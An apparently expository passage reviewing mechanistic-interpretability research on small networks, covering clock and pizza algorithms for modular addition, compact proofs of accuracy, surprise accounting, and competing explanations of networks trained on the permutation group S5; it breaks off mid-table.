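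With only one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. These are the failures the pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers that mixed constant and standard attention. As the share of standard attention increased, the networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

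The logits alone can still be misleading. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of their main constant-attention network, which should use the pizza algorithm. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%. This happens because the neurons also contain smaller waves at twice the main frequency. Points that are opposite each other at the main frequency coincide at twice that frequency, so these waves add to the logit of the right answer exactly where the pizza is weak, and the corrected output resembles a clock's. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value half of ReLU, the clock formula explained 85% and the pizza formula 99%.

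### One description for both

Two groups of results suggest that the clock and the pizza are more alike than their names imply. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, the remainders of a number from 0 to 90 when divided by 7 and 13 are enough to identify it. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. A prime p has no such factors, but each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order, and a ReLU neuron of that frequency is active only for a group of neighbours on that circle. The groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer.

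This account explains why a few frequencies suffice. A theorem in the same work implies that, for p = 113 and waves of height 1, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer at least 0.4 ahead of every other. Most of the transformers that Yip and colleagues trained, with p = 59, have three to five main frequencies. When the modulus was 66, the networks also favoured frequencies that divide 66, for which the groups are exact. But the account is deliberately abstract and covers both clocks and pizzas, so it doesn't determine which of them a given network computes, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

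Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that the two kinds of transformer use the same representation and that the clock does not arise naturally. Their argument starts from neurons whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two phases are equal, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

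Whatever φ is, the neuron's input is a mixture of the same two quantities, twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. All neurons of one frequency together therefore describe a flat disc. If the two phases are independent, the inputs depend on four quantities, the sines and cosines of wa and wb separately, which describe a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the clock's cos(w(a + b)).

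The theorem cannot rule out the clock without measurements, because it assumes that the neurons receive sums, and in a clock they receive products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the inputs to all neurons of one frequency in a clock and a pizza, both from the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. In a perceptron with separate inputs for the two numbers, four directions explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

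This is strong evidence that the neurons in the two transformers receive much the same input. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, since their tests cover the whole path from the embeddings to the logits. Most likely, "clock" and "pizza" are good names for two patterns of output, but "clock" is a poor description of what enters the MLP.

The exact solution leads to the same view, since it contains the square of the pizza's extra factor when φ₁ = φ₂. When the phases are independent, the logits are those of a clock, even though the network has no attention. The relation between the two phases therefore determines both the shape that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find and the form of the logits.

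Testing only the networks' answers could not have revealed this. For p = 59, a clock, a pizza and a look-up table can all answer all 3,481 pairs correctly. Logits carry more information, but those of a corrected pizza can look like those of a clock. The formulas show where inside the network the candidates must differ, such as in a neuron's phases or its response to opposite points, and give a value to expect at each place.

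Exact formulas only help explain a trained network when the right one is among the candidates. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had embeddings that passed their strict test for circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve and still reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. Zhong and colleagues had no formula for these networks and left their analysis to later work.

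## Proofs of accuracy shorter than testing every input

All the checks in the previous section involved running a network on its inputs, which is easy with 3,481 pairs. Most tasks have far too many inputs to test them all, and a network that passes on a sample may still fail on other inputs. A good explanation of how the weights produce correct answers may make it possible to prove, by a calculation on the weights alone, that the network is right on a certain share of all inputs.

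A verifier is a program that carries out this calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, write it as V(θ, E), where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the explanation. It returns an accuracy b that the network is guaranteed to reach. Three properties matter:

- Soundness: b is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.
- Tightness: b is close to the true accuracy. The usual measure is b divided by the true accuracy.
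- Compactness: the verifier needs little computation.

A verifier that always returns 0% as its lower bound on accuracy is sound and takes no work, but the bound is vacuous. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most work. A compact proof lies between these two trivial extremes. An explanation is useful here if it leads to a bound well above 0% with much less work than trying every input.

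Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, written once, that the verifier computes a valid lower bound on accuracy for every network of a given architecture. The second is the record of running the verifier on one particular network. The second part is much longer, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Because the verifier is sound for all weights, the bound holds even if the explanation of how the network works is wrong, though it will then be low.

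The proofs in this section concern accuracy over all inputs, whereas most formal verification of neural networks shows that small changes to one input don't change the network's answer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is closer to that work, since it extends findings about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it.

### From a formula to a guarantee

With an exact weight solution, the general recipe has four steps:

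1. Build the idealised network, whose weights are those the explanation predicts.
2. Find its margin on each input, or a lower bound on it.
3. Bound how far the residual can move any logit.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is more than twice that distance.

The factor of two is there because the residual may lower the right answer's logit and raise a wrong one's at the same time.

The second step is easy for the 18-neuron network for p = 5 because its logits depend only on n + m − q. A forward pass on 0 + 0 gives 9 for the right answer and −2.25 for each of the others, and every other pair of inputs gives the same five numbers in shifted positions, so one pass is enough to show that the margin is 11.25 for all 25 pairs. A trained network also has 100% accuracy if each of its logits differs from this network's by less than 5.625.

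For the third step, suppose that every trained weight is within ε of its value in the formula. A neuron's contribution to a logit is (x + y)² · v, where x and y are its two selected input weights and v is its output weight. This expands to a sum of four products of three weights each. The weights in the formula are cosines, so they lie between −1 and 1, and each product can change by at most (1 + ε)³ − 1. With 18 neurons, a logit can change by at most 72 · ((1 + ε)³ − 1). For ε = 0.025 this is 5.54, just under the limit. A verifier that finds all 270 weights within 0.025 of the formula can therefore return an accuracy of 100%.

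With only 25 pairs, testing them all would be no harder than using this argument. With p = 113, the same argument works only if every weight is within about 0.02 of the value the formula gives. The verifier reads about 171,000 weights and runs one forward pass, while testing all 12,769 pairs takes more than 700 million multiplications in the output layer alone.

The fourth step matters when the margin varies. If the network for p = 5 uses the same input weights for both numbers, its margin is 22.5 on the five pairs of equal numbers and 5.625 on the other 20. If the verifier can only guarantee that no logit moves by more than 4, it can count the five pairs but not the other 20, so it returns 20% even if the network answers every pair correctly.

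The bound in the third step is also very loose, because it covers the case where every error in every neuron pushes a logit in the same direction. If each weight is off by 0.025 in a random direction, a logit typically moves by 0.3 or less, about a twentieth of the bound.

Trained networks are also harder to verify because their phases are not evenly spaced. As a result, their by-products do not cancel completely and their logits are not exact shifts of one another. The verifier must either count the leftover by-products as part of the residual, which loosens the bound, or calculate the margin for many more cases, which lengthens the proof.

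### The largest of K numbers

Gross and colleagues developed their method on a different task, finding the largest of K numbers. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, on lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, few enough to try them all, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The explanation came from ordinary reverse engineering. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 23 gets about 40 times as much attention as 20. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output. A number's position in the list hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this affects only lists containing only such numbers, about one in 7,000.

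Gross and colleagues derived 102 verifiers from this explanation, counting the one that tries every input. The table shows some of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Verifier | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers and combine the worst cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
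| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with a simplified attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Check pairs, with a cruder bound on attention errors | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second verifier needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, allowing for the worst order in each. This is enough because of how attention works. Apart from a positive factor, the network's preference for a wrong answer over the right one is a sum with one term per position in the list. The last number has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position. If position has no effect, then for any given largest and last number, the sum is highest when the remaining places all hold the same number. If the network gets those lists right, it also gets the lists with more variety right.

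The faster verifiers cannot check every triple of numbers. They calculate the worst effect of each part of the network separately and add these up, even if no real list produces all of them at once. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. The verifier gives the unexplained part of the network whatever values do the most harm, whereas ordinary ablation deletes that part.

Knowledge of the network can tighten the bound. Suppose one part contributes 0 if the largest number is x and 10 if it is y, while another part contributes 10 for x and 0 for y, give or take 0.1. The total is never below 9.9, but adding the parts' separate minima gives a bound of −0.1, because the first minimum occurs with x and the second with y. If the verifier first moves the second part's average for x and for y into the first part, the first part's minimum becomes 10 and only ±0.1 is left in the second, so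 the bound rises to 9.9. This averaging trick, listed in the table, doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation. It works because the explanation identifies which numbers each part mainly depends on.

The amount of computation saved grows with the length of the list. For 20 numbers, testing every list would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The verifier that checks triples took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. Sampling could give a more precise estimate, but no guarantee.

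Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, partly because the explanation is only approximately true. The 64 × 64 table of attention scores is close to a single pattern in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among verifiers that used this simplification, bounds were tighter for networks in which the pattern was more dominant. Across all the verifiers, however, those that used more of the explanation gave looser bounds. Gross and colleagues consider these results consistent, because using more of the explanation means compressing the network further, and each imperfect compression step discards something the verifier must allow for.

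Gross and colleagues consider the accumulation of small errors the most serious obstacle. The attention table is a product of four matrices, and its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Multiplying the matrices takes time, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately and bound the four errors. But without knowing how the errors combine, the verifier must allow for the worst combination. The resulting bound on the table's error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy becomes trivial. The same thing happened in the network for p = 5, where 18 neurons were enough to make the bound 20 times too large. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up.

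### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

Networks that find the largest number have no MLP, but the transformers that add do, and it was the part of them that remained unexplained. Yip and colleagues studied the MLP in their constant-attention transformers for p = 59. They wanted a description of it that a verifier could check in time proportional to the number of MLP weights, without running the MLP on every pair of inputs.

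Consider the neurons with one frequency, and write w for 2πk/59 as before. A neuron with input phase φ receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, and these combine into a product:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first factor is the same for all neurons of this frequency. Its size can therefore be taken outside the ReLU, where it becomes the pizza's extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Only its sign stays inside. The output weight for an answer c is close to cos(wc + 2φ), since the output phase is about twice the input phase. Leaving aside the sign and the common factor, the neuron contributes

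ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit of c. The network adds up such terms for many phases around the circle. With ever more neurons, the sum would approach an integral over all phases from −π to π, which can be worked out exactly:

1. Let t = w(a + b)/2 + φ and d = w(a + b − c). Then wc + 2φ = 2t − d, so the quantity to integrate is ReLU(cos t) · cos(2t − d).
2. The ReLU is zero on half of the circle. On the other half, from t = −π/2 to π/2, it has no effect, which leaves cos t · cos(2t − d).
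3. Since cos(2t − d) = cos 2t · cos d + sin 2t · sin d, the expression has two parts. The part with sin 2t takes opposite values at t and −t, so it cancels.
4. What remains is cos d multiplied by the integral of cos t · cos 2t over this half of the circle, which is 2/3.

A layer of ReLU neurons can double an angle in this way. The result is ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks at the right answer. If the common factor is negative, shifting every φ by half a turn reverses the sign inside the ReLU and leaves the output weight unchanged, so the integral is the same.

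In a real network, the sum has finitely many terms. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a rectangle under the curve. The neuron's phase determines where the verifier evaluates the curve's height, and the size of its weights determines the rectangle's width. The network then approximates the area under the curve by adding the areas of these rectangles.

This picture leads to a short proof. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x part integrates to zero. For the |x| part, the curve changes by at most 2 units per radian, whatever a, b and c are, so the height error at any point in a rectangle is at most twice that point's distance from the phase where the verifier evaluated the curve. Adding up these errors requires only the phases and widths, so one pass through the neurons covers all inputs and answers. A second error term accounts for output phases that are not exactly twice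 the input phases.

Yip and colleagues compared the bound with the real error for the four main frequencies of one network. They express both as fractions of the integral's average size, so any value below 1 is better than predicting zero for every output.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

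The bounds are non-vacuous in this sense, but they are 11 to 16 times the real error. One reason is that a rectangle that is too high often lies next to one that is too low, so their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to account for this.

They repeated the calculation on the 100 of their 151 transformers in which every neuron's input and output frequencies match. These networks have 358 main frequencies in total, and all the measured errors were below 0.1 at 295 of them. The median bound at those 295 was 0.40, less than half the 0.85 that predicting zero would give. The method works almost everywhere the integral describes the neurons well, but that condition excludes a third of the networks and nearly a fifth of the frequencies in the rest.

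These figures do not guarantee accuracy, because they bound only one source of error in the MLP and the proof leaves out several terms, such as the MLP's biases and the signal that bypasses it. A rough calculation shows that the bounds are too loose even when those terms are ignored. In the most favourable case, where a = b and the four waves are equally high, the right answer scores 4 and the strongest wrong answer, which is off by 19, scores about 1.9. Correct answers are therefore certain only if no logit moves by more than about 1.05. In the same units, the four proved bounds add up to about 1.4, and the measured errors to about 0.1. The description of the MLP is accurate enough to explain the right answers, but the proof is not yet tight enough to guarantee them.

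The bound also omits the smaller waves at twice the main frequency, which correct the pizza algorithm where it is weak. In about 84% of neurons across the trained networks, the second-largest wave has this frequency. Its phase is usually close to twice the main phase plus half a turn. Treated as a separate integral, this wave adds a multiple of −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logit. The factor −cos(w(a − b)) is almost 1 when a and b are nearly opposite points, where the main wave contributes almost nothing.

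### Proofs built from learned features

In both studies, people had to find an explanation and then write a proof that fit it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate writing the proof by deriving it from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a dictionary method that describes the activations in several layers with one list of features, few of which are active on any given input. The same approach would apply to any network for which someone can train a crosscoder.

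The proof bounds the error layer by layer. If the features reproduce one layer's activations to within some error, the next layer can multiply that error by at most a fixed factor, its Lipschitz constant. It also adds a new error, because passing the reconstructed activations through the layer does not give exactly what the crosscoder predicts for the next one. Small errors are again the main problem, because they can compound. If every layer could triple an error and add 0.01, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 1.21 after four layers.

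Some of the new error comes from interactions between features. If one feature raises a ReLU neuron's input by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the neuron outputs 0. Separately, the first feature would produce 1 and the second 0, so adding these outputs gives 1 instead of 0. The proof therefore keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the other features' contributions as error.

This suggests training the crosscoder to make that error small. On a small language model that writes children's stories, *Interactions between crosscoder features* adds a penalty for every contribution except the strongest one. The penalty raises the strongest feature's share of the total contribution at an average neuron from 30% in the standard crosscoder to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In a test on the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron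 preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance with the penalty and 10% without it.

The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The proof is also incomplete for attention and does not yet cover layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers. Even a complete version would check the features on one example at a time, so it would bound the loss on a given dataset and save only the computation needed to run the model on each example. By contrast, the verifiers for the largest number and for the integral cover many inputs with one calculation.

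### Does a short proof require understanding?

Gross and colleagues argue that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide understanding of the network. As evidence, they count the free parameters that each proof leaves to be looked up instead of explained. There are about a billion in the proof that tries every list, about 16,000 in the proof that checks triples, and between 4,000 and 8,000 in the shortest proofs. But they derived all their short proofs from an explanation they already had, so some connection between short proofs and understanding was to be expected. The result does not show that a short proof is impossible without an explanation.

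A network can have a short proof of accuracy even if it has learned no rule. The look-up table network described earlier has no waves, only p² neurons, one per entry in the addition table. To prove its accuracy, the verifier checks that each neuron has a 1 in the three right places and zeros everywhere else. If so, the right answer always scores 4 and every other answer scores 2, so the accuracy is 100%. For p = 113, the verifier reads about 4.3 million weights, while testing every pair would take about 18 billion multiplications. The proof takes time proportional to the number of weights, which is the standard that Yip and colleagues set for a good description of an MLP.

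This proof does seem to rely on understanding, since the verifier uses a complete account of how the table works. But that weakens the claim, because a short proof then shows only that someone, or some program, has found a regularity in the weights. The regularity need not be an interesting algorithm or explain why the network would generalise from half of the table. Absolute length does distinguish the two cases, because the verifier has to check only 171,000 weights in the network of cosines for p = 113. Anyone using proof length to measure insight should therefore not divide it by the size of the network.

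The converse claim, that understanding leads to a short and tight proof, has weaker support. The integral describes the neurons that Yip and colleagues studied to within 5%, but the proof guarantees only 48% to 70%. A fair objection is that a worst-case bound can be low even when the explanation is a good approximation. The low bound may mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is right but omits some harmless noise, or that the arithmetic of the bound is crude. The arithmetic alone can make a large difference, since the averaging trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy for the largest number without changing the explanation.

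Gross and colleagues answer that poor bounds indicate gaps in understanding. If nobody can explain why the errors in four matrices don't accumulate, something about the network remains unexplained. This argument is persuasive when the errors have an undiscovered structure, as with the neighbouring rectangles whose errors cancel. It is less persuasive if the errors are random, because there may be no further explanation to find. For random errors, Gross and colleagues suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating the typical effect of the noise.

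Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a test for explanations found by any method, because the bound measures accuracy and the length of the proof measures simplicity. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get non-vacuous bounds for much larger models. On the evidence so far, the test is more reliable when the bound is high, because a high bound from a short calculation holds whatever the residual contains. A low bound is weak evidence by itself, but it can still help to compare two explanations of the same network if both proofs have the same length and use the same bounding methods. Work on networks for group operations made such a comparison, and the more detailed explanation gave the tighter bound.

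## When an explanation is complete

A compact proof rates an explanation by the accuracy it can guarantee. Researchers who write that they have completely reverse engineered a network usually mean something else by "complete", and they do not all mean the same thing. There are at least three possibilities:

- The explanation reproduces the network's outputs.
- It accounts for every weight.
- It leaves nothing surprising about how well the network performs.

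Nanda and colleagues' account of the transformer reproduces its outputs well but leaves the MLP's weights unexplained. An exact weight solution explains them, apart from the residual.

Taken literally, both standards are too easy to meet. A table of all 12,769 answers reproduces the outputs of a perfect network, and a copy of the weights accounts for every weight, but neither explains anything. The standard of unsurprising performance avoids this problem by also counting the size of the explanation.

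### Surprise accounting

This standard comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also supported Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes explanations that resemble proofs but approximate the error terms that a proof would have to bound. The result is a mechanistic estimate of the network's performance, deduced from its weights without sampling inputs. This estimate comes with no guarantee, but it can be much closer to the true accuracy than a worst-case bound.

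Surprise is measured in bits. A coin landing heads carries one bit, and an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which accompanies a collection of very small trained networks, adds up two amounts:

- Surprise in the explanation. Every check on the weights whose result was unlikely beforehand adds bits. Finding that a weight is positive costs one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 costs about eleven. Steps that would work for any weights cost nothing.
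- Surprise left over. If the network's true accuracy is still unexpected after the estimate, that adds bits too.

ARC then compares the total surprise with the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training is a search through possible weights, and a search makes unlikely results less surprising. If someone tries 1,024 random networks and keeps the best one, a result with odds of 1 in 1,024 needs no further explanation, because the search supplied ten bits of optimisation. ARC calls the network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation.

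By this measure, testing every input usually explains nothing. For example, a network that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 16.8 million possible inputs. If all 64 answers were equally likely beforehand, each correct answer carries six bits of surprise, for a total of about 100 million. Training can supply at most as many bits of optimisation as the weights contain. Unless the network has more than three million 32-bit weights, a complete test therefore leaves more bits of surprise than training could have supplied.

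ARC has made such counts only for networks with at most a few dozen weights. In practice it mostly uses an easier standard. An explanation meets this standard if its estimate of the network's accuracy is as close to the true value as random sampling gets with the same amount of computation. By either standard, a description of what the neurons do is incomplete until it yields an estimate of the network's accuracy.

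### Permutations and their matrices

A dispute about small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group shows how much these standards can differ. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. Where brackets are placed doesn't affect the result. One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. For example, the numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p.

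The group in the dispute is S5, the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The product xy of two permutations means applying y first and then x. The order matters. If x swaps 1 and 2, and y swaps 2 and 3, then xy sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, while yx sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2.

The network is much like the two-layer network for modular addition, with ReLU activations. Each neuron has 120 weights for the first permutation, 120 for the second and 120 for the answer. The network also adds a constant, called a bias, to each answer's logit. There are 14,400 pairs of permutations to get right.

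A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For addition modulo p, the number n can be represented by a rotation by the angle wn, whose matrix contains cos(wn) and sin(wn). Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, so each frequency in the earlier sections defines a representation of this group.

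A 5 × 5 matrix can represent each permutation in S5 by rearranging the entries of a list of five numbers. All these matrices leave the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing the direction of that list leaves a four-dimensional representation called the standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning that it does not split into smaller ones. The same construction gives the rotations and reflections that rearrange the corners of a triangle for three objects, a tetrahedron for four, and the corresponding four-dimensional shape for five.

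S5 has seven irreducible representations. The sign representation, which also matters here, assigns +1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use these matrices directly:

1. The input weights turn a and b into their matrices.
2. The ReLU neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of ab.
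3. The output weights multiply the result by the matrix of the inverse of c, for each candidate answer c, and take the trace, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

The trace is highest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. In the standard representation, the trace equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. For rotations, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case of the proposal.

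The proposal reproduces the outputs of the main network well. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with these traces lowered the loss by 70%. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation and seven to the sign representation, while the other two never fired. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that corresponds to the matrix of the product ab in the standard representation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give.

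Chughtai and colleagues left open how ReLU neurons would multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. The matrix of ab accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons. The separate matrices of a and b accounted for 76.7%, and about 12% fitted none of the three. They suspected that this remainder was a by-product of multiplying with a ReLU. The explanation of the transformer for modular addition has a gap in the same place.

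In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, each neuron's input weights take only a few distinct values, and elements in the same coset share a value. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. For example, the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1 form a coset of that subgroup.

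A neuron of this kind helps to test whether xy sends 5 to 1. This happens exactly when y sends 5 to some object and x sends that same object to 1. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the weights depend only on which object that is:

| Object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for x, if x sends this object to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Weight for y, if y sends 5 to this object | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

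The two weights cancel only if the objects match. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so an output of zero could mean either a match or a negative sum. A second neuron, with the signs of all its input weights reversed, fires when the first neuron's sum is negative. If either neuron fires, xy does not send 5 to 1, and the output weights lower the logits of the 24 answers that do. Whether xy sends 5 to 1 is one of 25 such questions, one for each pair of objects, and their answers together identify the permutation.

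Stander and colleagues looked for evidence of cosets in 128 networks they trained on S5 and 100 they trained on S6, the group of permutations of six objects, by comparing every neuron with every subgroup. For over 99.2% of the neurons, some subgroup's cosets reduced the variance of the weights, in most cases almost to zero. Deleting the remaining neurons did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S5 networks. The output weights also fit the coset explanation, since those of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, while those of neurons for different but equivalent subgroups had a correlation of about zero.

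The logits could not distinguish the two accounts, because counting shared cosets and taking a trace lead to the same predictions. The number of the 25 cosets that contain both an answer c and ab equals the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, which is the trace plus 1. Chughtai and colleagues' 84.8% therefore supports both accounts equally, although the accounts describe different computations.

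### Structure that both accounts missed

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examines how the neurons relate to one another. Its formula uses a ρ-set, which is a set of vectors that each matrix of a representation ρ (rho) only rearranges. In the standard representation, the five corners form a ρ-set, because if x sends object 1 to object 3, the matrix of x moves corner 1 to corner 3.

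For every pair of vectors b and b′ from the ρ-set, there is a neuron with these weights, up to scale:

- b · ρ(x)a for the first permutation x,
- −a · ρ(y)b′ for the second permutation y,
- −b · ρ(z)b′ for the answer z.

The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. All neurons in the circuit share the vector a, which defines a direction. Each of the five corners has a position along this direction, which one can think of as its height.

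Let b be corner j and b′ corner i. The weight for x is the height of the object that x sends to j, and the weight for y is minus the height of the object that y sends i to. Heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 give the coset neuron in the table above. The output weight is −0.8 if z sends i to j and 0.2 otherwise.

Adding up the 25 neurons shows why the right answer wins:

1. Across the 25 neurons, every pair of heights occurs exactly once, whatever x and y are. The permutations only decide which neuron receives which pair. The activations therefore always add up to the same total, which is 40 for these heights.
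2. If every output weight were 0.2, each answer would get a logit of 0.2 × 40 = 8. But for each answer z, five neurons have the output weight −0.8, one for each object i, so z loses the activations of those five neurons.
3. Write g for x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the permutation that undoes y, applies z and then undoes x. The five activations measure how far g moves each object upwards, with downward moves counting as zero.

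So the logit of z is 8 minus the total distance by which g raises objects. If z is the right answer, xy, then g is the identity and raises nothing. Any other permutation raises at least one object.

| What g does | Total rise | Logit of z |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (z is the right answer) | 0 | 8 |
| Swaps 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Swaps 1 and 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Reverses the order of all five | 12 | −4 |

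The third row is the logit for yx in the earlier example, where x swaps 1 and 2 and y swaps 2 and 3.

The inputs affect the logits only through g, which describes how the proposed answer relates to the true one. All 14,400 input pairs therefore produce the same 120 logits in different orders, always with a margin of 2. In the 18-neuron network for modular addition, n + m − q plays the same role. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, and prove that in the standard representation the right answer gets the highest logit whatever a is.

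The traces only approximate these logits. Over the 120 answers in this example, the trace explains 53% of the variance, and so does the number of shared cosets. A network can follow the formula closely and still produce logits that roughly resemble traces without multiplying two matrices.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a list of weights that comes from a single representation and is constant on cosets must have the form b · ρ(x)a. So the two earlier accounts together already described each list of input weights, but not the relations between lists: the shared vector a, the link between a neuron's input and output weights, and the presence of every pair with equal total strength. The coset account does not specify which five values the weights should take, although a poor choice could leave many wrong combinations close to zero. It also omits the biases, which remove an unwanted term from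 the sign circuit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi open their framework with this dispute. They consider an explanation better if it is hard to vary, meaning that small changes make it fit worse or become more complicated. The coset account is easy to vary, because it would fit almost any set of values on the cosets. The formula is much harder to vary, because the choice of *a* fixes the input weights of every neuron in the circuit.

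### Bounds for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and used Gross and colleagues' method to turn both the coset account and their own into verifiers. The coset verifier averages the weights over each coset and uses the worst case for anything the account doesn't specify. The verifier for their formula needs only one forward pass to find the margin of its idealised network.

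| Verifier | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the formula | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The coset verifier found a positive margin in its idealised networks, but the allowance for the residual was much larger than that margin. Training networks without biases did not help. The formula's bound averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The 55 networks that fit the formula account for almost all of the mean.

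The time saved is modest for S5 but grows in proportion to the size of the group. The 0.75 seconds do not include the search for the representation and each neuron's vectors, so finding an explanation takes longer than checking one. Wu and colleagues ran that search several times per network and kept the result with the best bound, which does not weaken the guarantee.

The networks with poor bounds deviated in two ways. In some, the vector a differed between neurons. The heights then do not match across the circuit, so the activations do not add up to a fixed total and the logits depend on x and y separately. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor local solution. In other networks, some pairs of vectors had no neuron, so the network did not penalise certain mistakes on certain inputs. Wu and colleagues suspect that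 such a network approximates the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as the ReLU layer in Yip and colleagues' transformers approximates an integral.

Missing pairs were more common in other groups. The formula failed to describe 48% of the networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the group of even permutations of five objects. It therefore describes about half the networks well on the task it fits best, but does not yet explain how such networks combine group elements in general.

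Yet all 100 of the S5 networks had weights that came from single representations and were constant on cosets. On the evidence the earlier studies used, all of them would have counted as understood. Wu and colleagues found the deviations because they had failed to prove a bound. This may be the best argument for attempting such proofs even when they do not succeed.

### Interventions that did not tell the accounts apart

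Stander and colleagues had observed the networks and also changed them to test predictions from the coset account, and the results matched. For example, the account requires the two sets of input weights to cancel, so reversing the sign of one set should ruin the network, while reversing both should do no harm.

Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so the coset account cannot apply.

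| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
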